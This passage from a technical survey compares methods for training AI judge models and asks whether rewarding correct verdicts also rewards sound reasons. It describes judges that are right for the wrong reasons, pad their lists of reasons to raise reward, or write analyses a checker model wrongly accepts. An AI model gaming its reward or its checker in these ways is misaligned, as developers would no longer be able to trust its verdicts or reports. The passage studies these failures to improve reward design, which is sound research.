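| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |

Measured this way, the two kinds of judge are equally accurate. They also stay close when each has more computing time. The 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge reached 74.8% when it averaged 32 scores per answer, and the pairwise judge reached 73.7% with 32 votes. On human preferences, the pairwise judge scored 67.0% and the pointwise judge 65.1%. The pointwise judge writes somewhat shorter judgements, but it has to write one for each answer.

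### Sharing credit between two judgements

J1's pointwise training gives a single shared reward to two judgements written separately. If one judgement scores a good answer 8 and the other scores a bad answer 9, both receive a reward of 0, although the 8 may be reasonable. Two later methods give each judgement its own reward.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a list of criteria for a question and a judge to check each answer against the list. It samples several judgements of each answer and compares each score with the other answer's average score. A judgement earns a reward of 1 if it scores the better answer above the worse answer's average, or the worse answer below the better answer's average.

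*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a win rate as the reward instead. When a judgement scores the better answer, its reward is the share of the worse answer's scores that are lower than the score it gives. When it scores the worse answer, its reward is the share of the better answer's scores that are higher. A format gate also applies.

Suppose the better answer receives scores of 9, 8, 8 and 4, and the worse one receives 5, 9, 3 and 2. For J1's rule, assume a program matches the judgements in that order.

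| Answer | Score | J1, matched one to one | Against the average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Better | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Better | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Better | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Worse | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Worse | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One-to-one matching penalizes a reasonable 8 because it was paired with a 9, and rewards the 4 because it was paired with a 2. Comparing each score with the average identifies both unusual judgements, the 4 and the 9. The win rate gives the 9 no credit and the 4 partial credit.

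Jiang and colleagues also calculate how much averaging helps. If the answers' true scores differ by $\Delta$ and each judgement adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with $n$ judgements per answer the chance that a judgement earns its reward is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. When $\Delta=\sigma$, this is 76% with one judgement per answer and 81% with four, and it can't exceed 84%. Averaging removes the noise from the other answer's scores, while the noise in the judgement's own score remains, as it should if the reward is to discourage it.

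The methods also group the rewards differently. Jiang and colleagues put the judgements of both answers into one GRPO group. Hu and colleagues use a separate group for each answer because the two sets of judgements respond to different prompts, and this worked better in their ablation. But separate groups can exaggerate small differences. In the example, the better answer's win rates of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50 become advantages of +0.58 for the three high scores and −1.73 for the score of 4. The score of 9 for the worse answer is a much more serious error, but its advantage is −1.68.

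### Ties and crowded scores

Ties are the most visible drawback of scoring each answer alone. Rewards such as J1's and DeepSeek-GRM's discourage ties by treating them as errors, but a judge with few available scores will still produce many. When Jiang and colleagues' judge gave a yes or no for each criterion, it tied on 29% of pairs in InfoBench and 26% in IFBench, two tests of instruction-following. Hu and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. In preliminary tests, they found that steps of 0.1 often produced scores that the judge's evidence didn't support.

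One remedy, from Jiang and colleagues, is to replace each yes or no with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", so a confident yes counts for more than a doubtful one. On InfoBench this put 98 of 140 tied pairs in the right order, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench it ordered 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random probabilities, so the judge's probabilities did not help break those ties. But of the 255 pairs that the judge had already ranked correctly, they preserved 234, while random probabilities preserved 130.

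Averaging several judgements takes more computation but is more dependable. With four judgements per answer, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 69.7% to 75.0% on PPE's checkable questions and from 79.8% to 83.2% on RM-Bench. They attribute much of the gain to fewer ties.

Pointwise scores can also cluster together. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another pairwise judge to score both answers, and its scores for better and worse answers were further apart than the pointwise judge's. A judge that is given both answers can adjust its scores to reflect how much they differ. A pointwise judge gets full reward for scoring the better answer 7.1 and the worse one 7.0, so the reward does little to widen the gap once the judge reliably gets the order right.

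Ranking depends on the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$, so a narrow range of scores does little harm if the noise shrinks with it. If the noise stays the same, random differences decide more of the rankings. Hu and colleagues measured the noise by scoring the same answers four times, each time with newly written criteria. Training reduced the variance of the scores from 1.42 to 0.44, and average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 81.1%.

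The remaining drawback of a pointwise judge is that it never compares answers directly. It may emphasize accuracy when it scores one answer and tone when it scores the next. To reduce this problem, Hu and colleagues have the judge write its criteria from the question alone and apply them to every answer. They first tested the idea on an untrained judge, Qwen3-Max. On RewardBench2, which has four answers per question, it scored 76.7% without explicit criteria, 78.8% with separate criteria for each answer and 79.8% with shared criteria. Shared criteria still can't help the judge notice a flaw that is obvious only next to a better answer.

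### Choosing between the two

The number of answers matters more than the small differences in accuracy when choosing between a pairwise and a pointwise judge. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 runs, or 240 in both orders. Scoring them separately takes 16 runs, or 64 with four judgements each. A pointwise judge is therefore the better choice for scoring many answers to the same prompt, provided developers have enough compute to average several scores per answer. J1's large pointwise judge did much worse on human preferences with single scores.

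A pairwise judge is the better choice when there are only two answers and they differ subtly. Developers should train it on both orders, with a reward or comparison that links them, and still run it in both orders when they use it. Even the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs when the answers were swapped, and only a second run can reveal which ones. Developers can then treat those pairs as ties.

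## Does rewarding the right verdict also reward sound reasons?

Apart from the format checks, every reward described so far depends only on the judge's verdict or score, so a judge can earn full reward with bad reasons. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. Two judgements sampled from the same model both choose A, so an outcome reward gives each of them 1. One points out the conversion error, but the other calls "about 5 minutes" correct and prefers A because A uses the customary rounded speed of light.

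### How many right verdicts are lucky?

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on a share $q$ of pairs and is always right when it does. On the rest it guesses between the two answers and is right half the time. The fraction of its right verdicts that rest on no sound reason is

$$\frac{(1-q)/2}{q+(1-q)/2}=\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

At $q=0.6$, the judge is right on 80% of pairs, and 25% of those right verdicts are lucky. The lucky verdicts all receive the outcome reward too. For a judge with accuracy $a$, the lucky fraction of right verdicts is $(1-a)/a$. This is 11% for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 43% for one that is right 70% of the time.

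The problem is much smaller in mathematics, where a guessed number is almost never correct. Wang and colleagues found that models very rarely reached a correct answer to competition mathematics problems through an invalid solution. On preference pairs, they found flawed critiques behind 26% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter judge that Chen and colleagues had trained on verdicts.

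These figures fall in the range the formula gives for ordinary judges, but the formula leaves out two things. Wang and colleagues also count a critique as flawed if it is true but trivial, and a judge that writes one hasn't necessarily guessed. A judge with bad reasons can also be right more than half the time. If it picks the longer answer whenever it can't reason soundly, and the longer answer is better in 70% of those pairs, 32% of its right verdicts rest on length. This is worse for training than guessing, because the habit earns reward more often than not, so training reinforces it.

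### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

To measure whether reasons are sound, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares them with reasons given by experts. The team used HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with experts' explanations of their choices. They took 250 pairs from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks) and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into single points. GPT-5 kept only concrete faults and dropped remarks that were vague or contradicted each other. The team then kept pairs with three to seven points, an average of 4.4 per pair.

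A judge taking this test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the judge's list with the experts' and scores each expert point from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons expresses it. Each reason can match only one point, so a judge can't cover the list with one broad remark. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of expert points it recovers.

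The team tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 0.4 of the points. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips that mention playing in advance, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts noted that answer A uses hashtags, runs over 100 characters and never names the game, and that answer B omits the idea of playing in advance. Both models correctly preferred B. o3's reasons covered three of the four points, including the length of A's advertisements. o3-mini's reasons covered none. They included B's emoji and its compliance with the limit, which o3-mini based on the claim "Under 100 Characters" in B's heading.

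The Qwen team uses "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety research, including work that the team cites, the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well during training to hide different aims. A judge can be right for the wrong reasons simply because a shortcut worked, and these experiments don't test whether any model had hidden aims.

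The measurements are stable. When the team replaced the matching model with DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed ($R^2=0.983$). A second test, which used 207 pairs of creative writing and different annotators, ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.85). But this doesn't establish that the missing expert points were the ones that mattered.

### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

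The Qwen team then trained a judge with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts. The judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 test and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. The team also had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody could check also became more common.

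This was not visible in the judge's accuracy. The judge earned almost the same verdict reward throughout training as a second judge that the team also rewarded for its reasons. The team argues that careful checking is only weakly connected to the reward, so the judge drops it for easier cues that work nearly as well. If careful comparison led to the right verdict 82% of the time and vague praise 80% of the time, the average reward would differ by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and even a slight pressure in favour of shorter or more familiar wording could outweigh that difference.

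Some of the measured decline may come from a change in phrasing. The experts' lists contain only faults, so a judge that switches from criticizing the losing answer to praising the winning one can match fewer of them, even if it identifies the same difference. In one of the team's examples, the experts faulted answer B for lacking a "Unique Abilities" section. The matching model credited the untrained judge for noting that answer A had that section, but gave the verdict-trained judge no credit for writing that A included all the required sections. But phrasing can't explain the increase in reasons that nobody could check.

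Other studies have found less consistent effects. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), verdict-only training raised the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge but barely changed it for an 8-billion-parameter one (45.8% to 44.6%). Sun and colleagues trained judges by imitation and DPO on a fixed set of judgements. When they left out the pairs that contrast two right verdicts with different reasons, agreement with the experts' points still rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.221. This is weak evidence against the decay, because some of the judgements came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the remaining examples may still have been selected in a way that favoured good reasons. Training on a fixed set of examples also limits how far the judge can drift towards whatever wording earns reward, as it can under reinforcement learning.

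### Multiplying the two rewards

The Qwen team's remedy is to multiply the verdict reward by a rationale reward. For the rationale reward they use average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for placing relevant results near the top. If the experts made $H$ points and the judge lists $n$ reasons, the full reward is

$$r=c\times\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P_k m_k$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches an expert point and 0 otherwise. $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The table shows the reward when the experts made four points, the judge's reasons match three of them, and the verdict is right.

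| Positions of the matching reasons | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 4 | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 | 0.60 |
| 3, 4, 5 | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 | 0.36 |

A wrong verdict cancels the reward for even a perfect list of reasons. When the team rewarded only the rationale, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. It could list three serious faults in A and still choose A, because the reward didn't depend on the choice.

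Wang and colleagues, on a different team at Alibaba, add the two rewards instead. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ if its main criticisms resemble a human's. They give the bonus when the F1 score between the two lists of criticisms exceeds 0.5. F1 here is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the lists.

The two designs treat a right verdict with unmatched reasons differently. Take a group of eight judgements of the same pair, with five right verdicts and three wrong ones. The experts made four points, each judgement lists five reasons, and $\lambda$ is 1. GRPO gives these advantages:

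| Judgement | Verdict only | Product | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, matches at 1, 3, 4 (two judgements) | +0.77 | +1.42 | +0.94 |
| Right, matches at 3, 4, 5 (two) | +0.77 | +0.46 | +0.94 |
| Right, no matches (one) | +0.77 | −0.94 | −0.13 |
| Wrong (three) | −1.29 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

The product gives a right verdict with no matching reasons the same reward as a wrong verdict. That is appropriate if the verdict was lucky, but a mistake if the judge had a good reason that the experts didn't mention. The bonus also discourages such a judgement, but much less.

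Both designs provide a signal when all eight verdicts are right, because the reasons still differ. If four judgements receive a reward of 0.60 and four receive 0.36, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

### Adding reasons to raise the reward

In the Qwen team's formula, extra reasons at the end of the list never lower the score. A judge whose matches are at positions 1, 3 and 4 scores 0.60 whether it stops there or adds ten more reasons that match nothing. If the fourteenth reason matches the last expert point, the score rises by $\frac{4}{14}\times\frac{1}{4}\approx0.07$. A judge can therefore gain by adding many minor complaints, including invented ones, as long as it puts its best reasons first.

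The team's evaluation wouldn't reveal this habit, because it limits every judge to a fixed number of reasons and training does not. Low rates of vague reasons wouldn't rule the habit out either, because a trivial complaint can be specific.

F1 discourages padding because each extra reason that matches no expert point lowers the score. With three matches and four expert points, F1 is 0.75 for a list of four reasons and 0.33 for a list of fourteen. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the judge could list up to seven reasons and still earn the bonus. Wang and colleagues also considered recall, which measures only how many of the human's points the judge finds, but rejected it because it tended to cause reward hacking. Average precision, unlike recall, rewards good order, but neither penalizes unmatched reasons added at the end of the list. A developer who wants to keep rewarding order could cap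 the list at five reasons during training as well.

### Does it produce a better judge?

The Qwen team trained two sizes of judge with each reward, keeping the rest of the training the same. They then used the two larger judges to train a policy, starting from a 30-billion-parameter model, and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts and creative writing tasks.

| Test | Verdict reward | Verdict × reasons |
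|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Policy, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Policy, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |

Both judges improved on both benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The larger judge improved most on code in JudgeBench (76.2% to 95.2%) and on chat in RM-Bench (68.7% to 74.9%), but didn't improve on mathematics in either. This fits the argument about luck, since a judge can solve a mathematics problem and compare the result with both answers, while in chat it can more easily pick the better answer for a superficial reason.

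The policy's gain on creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the margins for hard prompts overlap. The team attributes the creative writing result to implicit constraints, such as required elements and word limits, which a careful judge checks. The rationale reward hardly improved the judge's reasons on creative writing, where rationale consistency was 0.239 before training and 0.253 after. Verdict-only training lowered it to 0.168. If better reasons caused the policy's gain, the benefit came mostly from preventing this decline.

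The higher scores may also come from additional training signal, because the rationale reward lets the judge learn more from the same pairs by using groups in which every verdict is right. Sun and colleagues tested the contribution of such groups separately by adding about 3,000 pairs of judgements that had all reached the right verdict but differed in the quality of their reasons. Their Llama judge was then right in both orders of the answers on 52.9% of RM-Bench, up from 46.7%, and on 42.6% of JudgeBench, up from 39.1%. These groups therefore contain useful information that verdict rewards don't use, but the result doesn't separate the value of sound reasons from the value of additional training examples. Training on deliberately mismatched human reasons would help separate the two, because it would also create differences within these groups without rewarding soundness.

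Wang and colleagues' rationale bonus raised their 7-billion-parameter judge's average score over seven tests by 1.8 points, from 61.6% to 63.4%. Their paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The bonus helped on every test. When they also gave it for wrong verdicts, the average was 62.8%. In their data, a wrong verdict almost always came with flawed critiques, so there was little good reasoning for the bonus to reward in those cases.

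### The limits of human reasons

Written reasons are expensive, and most preference datasets don't include them. The Qwen team argues that asking annotators for reasons adds little work, because many projects already do so to get annotators to label more carefully. This only helps with new datasets, and the team says the main limitation of its method is that it needs high-quality human annotations.

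When Wang and colleagues gave the rationale bonus on pairs with human critiques and used an ordinary verdict reward for the rest, the judge did worse than with verdict rewards throughout. They attribute this to conflicting signals, and solved it by training another model to predict the bonus where human critiques were missing. The extra work made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge, even with some operations running in parallel.

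The experts' lists are also incomplete. A sound reason that the experts missed earns no reward, and it can lower the reward for the reasons below it. Suppose a judge's first three reasons match the experts' list. If the judge puts a serious error that no expert noticed ahead of them, the matches move to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the reward falls from 0.75 to 0.48. Training then teaches the judge to rank what annotators usually notice above what matters most. The lists also leave out merits, so an answer's strengths count for little unless they correspond to a fault in the other answer.

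This also makes low scores hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o list the important issues in 500 human-annotated pairs, and it recovered only about 30% of the annotated issues. GPT-4o may have overlooked the rest, or another expert might also have chosen different points. A score of 0.4 would be close to expert agreement if two experts typically recovered 0.5 of each other's points, but far below it if they recovered 0.9.

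The matching model makes errors too. It receives only the two lists of reasons, without the question or the answers, so it can't determine whether an unmatched reason is valid or made up. Wang and colleagues checked their own matching method on 49 hand-labelled critiques, and the model they used for training classified 42 correctly. If the other seven are typical and the errors are random, the average gap in reward between good and bad critiques shrinks by about 29%. If the errors follow a pattern, the judge could also learn to phrase its reasons in ways that the matching model accepts. The Qwen team trained its judge with a smaller Qwen model as the matcher, then reduced this risk in its evaluation by measuring rationale consistency with DeepSeek-R1.

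Even a list that matches the experts' perfectly may not be the reason for the verdict. The product requires good reasons and a right verdict in the same judgement, but a judge could choose an answer by its length and then write the reasons an expert would expect. *Judging the Justification* partly tests for this by changing an important fact in one of the answers and checking whether the judge's reasons change with it. Training that rewarded better-supported reasons raised the share that did from 64.5% to 88.9% for the paper's Llama judge. The researchers acknowledge that such results don't establish how the model reaches its decision. Outside judging, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. Adding a reward for that dependence strengthened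 it without reducing accuracy.

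## Can another model check the judge's reasons?

Few preference datasets include human-written reasons, so developers often have nothing to compare a judge's rationale with. They can instead have a second model grade the rationale and include that grade in the judge's reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, which they call a meta-verifier, on grades from mathematicians.

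### A judge that invents errors

Shao and colleagues wanted a judge that could find mistakes in a mathematical proof without seeing a reference solution. They took 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. The judge learned to list the flaws in a proof and then give a score. Its first reward was a format gate multiplied by the distance reward, so the list of flaws did not affect the reward.

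Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A judge that gives it 0 earns the full reward, whether it found the division or cited an algebra mistake that isn't there.

To close this gap, mathematicians read the judge's analyses and graded them 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on these grades with the same kind of reward they had used for the judge. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and then grades the analysis. The grade is 0 if every reported error is invented and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all the reported errors are real, the analysis describes them accurately, and the score fits them. The judge's reward became

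$$r=f\times(1-|s-s^*|)\times m$$

where $f$ is the format gate, $s$ the judge's score, $s^*$ the expert's score and $m$ the meta-verifier's grade.

If all eight analyses of the flawed proof give the correct score of 0 but only three name the real error, the original reward is 1 for all eight and gives GRPO no training signal. The new reward is 1 for those three and 0 for the other five. The advantages are then +1.29 and −0.77, so training favours the analyses that name the real error.

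The new reward also makes the judge less likely to report minor flaws. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier checks only the errors that the analysis reports. It should accept an analysis that reports none, even when the proof contains obvious errors. The reward relies on the score to penalize missed errors.

Suppose the judge finds a possible small gap in an otherwise sound proof, and the gap is real with probability $p$. If the judge reports the gap and scores the proof 0.5, its reward is 1 when the gap is real and 0 when it isn't, for an average of $p$. If it reports nothing and scores the proof 1, its reward is 0.5 when the gap is real and 1 when it isn't, for an average of $1-p/2$. Reporting the gap gives a higher average reward only when $p$ is above 2/3. Under the original reward, a false report still earned 0.5, so the threshold was 1/2. For fatal errors, the threshold is 1/2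 under both rewards.

### How much did the analyses improve?

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the judge for raising them. They would have risen whether the judge had learned to report real errors or to write reports that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Testing on new proofs rules out memorization of the training proofs, but not this second possibility.

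The judge could also have raised its average by reporting fewer doubtful flaws, since an analysis with no flaws passes automatically. Its score accuracy didn't change, which limits how much of the increase this can explain, because a judge that called every proof flawless would have lost accuracy against the experts' scores. But the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the reported errors are real, since a judge could already get the right score with invented errors.

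Better evidence would come from mathematicians grading analyses from before and after the change, without knowing which were which. The closest evidence in the paper comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Expert graders found that the final model, which both writes and checks proofs, fully solved five of the six. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This suggests that passing enough checks is a sign that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

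### Labelling proofs without people

Expert scoring became slower as the problems got harder. Shao and colleagues first sped it up by showing the experts several of the judge's analyses for each proof. The experts then mainly had to decide whether the reported errors were real, which is the meta-verifier's job. For the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The judge writes several independent analyses of a proof.
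2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a valid error, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure repeats the analysis to catch errors that a single analysis would miss. If one analysis finds a subtle error 20% of the time, at least one of sixteen finds it with probability $1-0.8^{16}$, or 97%. Repetition also produces false alarms. If 5% of analyses wrongly report an error in a sound proof, there is a 56% chance that at least one of sixteen does.

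The meta-verifier has to remove these false alarms. Suppose it confirms an invented error 20% of the time, and the majority of five checks decides. An invented error then survives about 6% of the time. Even if a single analysis that passes these checks is enough to lower the score, the chance that a sound proof gets a wrong label falls from 56% to about 4.5%.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice, if the judge wrongly flags a correct step once, it may flag it every time, and the meta-verifier may make the same mistake. That risk is greater here because Shao and colleagues eventually trained one model to do both jobs. A type of error that the judge never detects is a more serious problem. Proofs that contain it get a label of 1, and the next version of the judge is rewarded for missing it too. The meta-verifier can't catch these errors because it only checks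 those that an analysis reports.

Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures. They also don't say how often both the judge and the meta-verifier missed an error.

### Writing the missing reasons with a model

A model can check a judge's critique of a proof by testing whether each reported error is real. That isn't enough for general preferences, because a criticism of a cover letter, for example, can be true and still have little to do with which of two letters is better. Most checkers for general preferences therefore compare the judge's rationale with a reference rationale.

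For R-Align, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the references. They told it which answer the label favoured and asked it to explain why. For pairs from HelpSteer3, it instead combined the annotators' reviews into a single explanation. During training, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, picks out the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale identifies them. The reward is

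$$r=c\times v$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right verdict and $v$ is 1 if the rationale matches the reference. Both are otherwise 0.

Lai and colleagues trained on preference pairs covering general chat, code and mathematics. The table shows results for their 14-billion-parameter judge. "Unsound" is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale doesn't match the reference.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | R-Align |
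|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | Unsound | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| RewardBench2 | Accuracy | 87.9 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | Unsound | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| PPE, human preferences | Accuracy | 65.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| | Unsound | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge also gave fewer unsound rationales when trained with R-Align, but its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the verdict-only judge's on every test. R-Align therefore improved the judges' reasons more consistently than their verdicts.

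"Unsound" may be too strong, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test references and also graded the rationales against them. A judge can lower its unsound rate by learning to explain preferences the way Gemini does. Gemini had the lowest rate of the models tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have more than one valid explanation, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models usually agree with the references. GPT-5 with reasoning had an unsound rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 3.4% on RewardBench2. Different companies built GPT-5 and Gemini, so the agreement isn't just one model recognizing its own style, but both models may still overlook the same things.

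The references may also contain the same kind of shortcuts as Liu and colleagues' hinted judgements, because Gemini had the label when it wrote most of them.

### Rewarding the differences that matter

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind RM-R1) hide the label from the model that writes the references. A large Qwen model lists the differences between two answers, quotes the relevant passages, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while extra length usually isn't. The model then writes criteria from the list without seeing the answers again, so that it can't tailor them to whichever answer it prefers. Finally, it applies the criteria and picks a winner.

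The team keeps a reference only if its winner matches the label and its quotations appear in the answers. This prevents the model from justifying a result it already knows, but like a verdict reward, it also accepts references whose winner is right by luck.

The judge learns to go through the same stages in a single judgement. Its reward is

$$r=c\times\frac{1}{K}\sum s$$

where $K$ is the number of points in the reference and the sum adds up how well each of the judge's points matches its counterpart, from 0 to 1. Two rules make this score harder to game. Each of the judge's points can match only one reference point, and only the judge's first $K$ points count.

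Suppose the reference has three points. A judge lists eight, and its second, fifth and seventh each match a different reference point perfectly. The judge would score 1 without the limit, but scores 1/3 with it because only the second point counts. Another judge writes only that A is "more accurate, complete and relevant", which half-matches all three points. This judge would score 0.5 if one statement could match several points, but scores 0.17 under the one-to-one rule. The limit also addresses the weakness in the Qwen team's reward, which doesn't penalize extra reasons at the end of the list.

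Chen and colleagues started with about 109,000 pairs. They used 50,000 for imitation, then chose 5,000 of medium difficulty for reinforcement learning. They compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsound | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Verdict reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict and reasons added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
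| RightDiff | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| RightDiff without the limit | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| RightDiff without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |

The verdict reward raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which deliberately uses style as a distraction. We would expect this if the judge had learned to rely on superficial cues. Without the limit, the judge listed more than twice as many differences, which shows that it tends to pad its list when allowed to. The last three rows differ so little in accuracy that repeated runs might change their order.

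Multiplying the rewards worked better than adding them. The additive reward in the table gives credit for good reasons even when the verdict is wrong, so its weaker result doesn't count against Wang and colleagues' bonus, which applies only to correct verdicts.

### Extending a small set of human critiques

Wang and colleagues use real human critiques where they have them and train a model to fill in the rest. Their training data includes 36,255 pairs from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and about 128,000 other pairs with labels only. On the pairs with human critiques, the judge can earn the bonus described earlier for matching a human's main criticisms. An unreadable judgement earns −1.

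On the second group, a model called MetaRM estimates the bonus. It is a copy of the judge with the final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. It reads the question, the two answers and the judge's critique, and predicts the total reward $\hat R$ that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. The judge's reward for a right verdict is

$$r=1+\max(0,\hat R-1)$$

In each training step, the researchers first score the judge's critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs against the human critiques. They use the results to update MetaRM, then use it on the pairs without human critiques. This order matters because the judge's writing changes during training. A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but gradually got worse.

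Updating MetaRM improved the finished judges modestly. On average over seven tests, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.5% without MetaRM, 54.9% with a frozen one and 55.5% with an updated one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6% in the same three setups. When Wang and colleagues hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3, using the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having all the critiques.

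In the full training run, the 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for an RM-R1 judge built from the same base model. The difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the two judges trained on different data. Wang and colleagues' data included training examples from HelpSteer3 and LitBench, the sources of two of the seven tests.

### Checking reasons without a reference

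Sun and colleagues object that agreement with a reference doesn't establish whether a rationale supports its verdict. Their method, DeCert, treats the rationale as an argument and scores it from 0 to 1 on three questions, without using a reference rationale:

- Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from the evidence given. DeCert breaks the rationale into individual claims, and a conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
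- Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important issues. Another model lists up to six of these from the question and answers, without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict.

To score decision support, DeCert gives each criterion a weight and assumes that any criterion the rationale doesn't address favours the rejected answer. For technical questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. In the percentage question, A gives 12 and B gives 15. If a rationale for choosing A establishes only that A is correct and B isn't, A gets 0.40 and the other 0.60 is assumed to favour B. The difference is −0.20, which becomes a decision support score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

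This is a low score for a rationale that settles the question. DeCert multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so the rationale would receive $0.40^{1/3}\approx0.74$ even with perfect soundness and coverage. If it added that A also followed the instructions better, it would receive 0.87. This scoring encourages judges to comment on every criterion, even when one is decisive.

Unlike the other methods, DeCert doesn't supply a reward during reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues use it to rank eight finished judgements of each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, by

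$$\frac{c+\lambda Q}{1+\lambda}$$

where $Q$ is the combined rationale score and $\lambda$ is below 1, so a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. They began with about 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. From the rankings, they took roughly 10,000 judgements for imitation and 8,000 contrasts for DPO, including the 3,000 or so between right verdicts described earlier.

| Test | Llama 8B, verdicts only → DeCert | Qwen 8B, verdicts only → DeCert |
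|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 63.3 → 67.0 | 73.5 → 76.2 |
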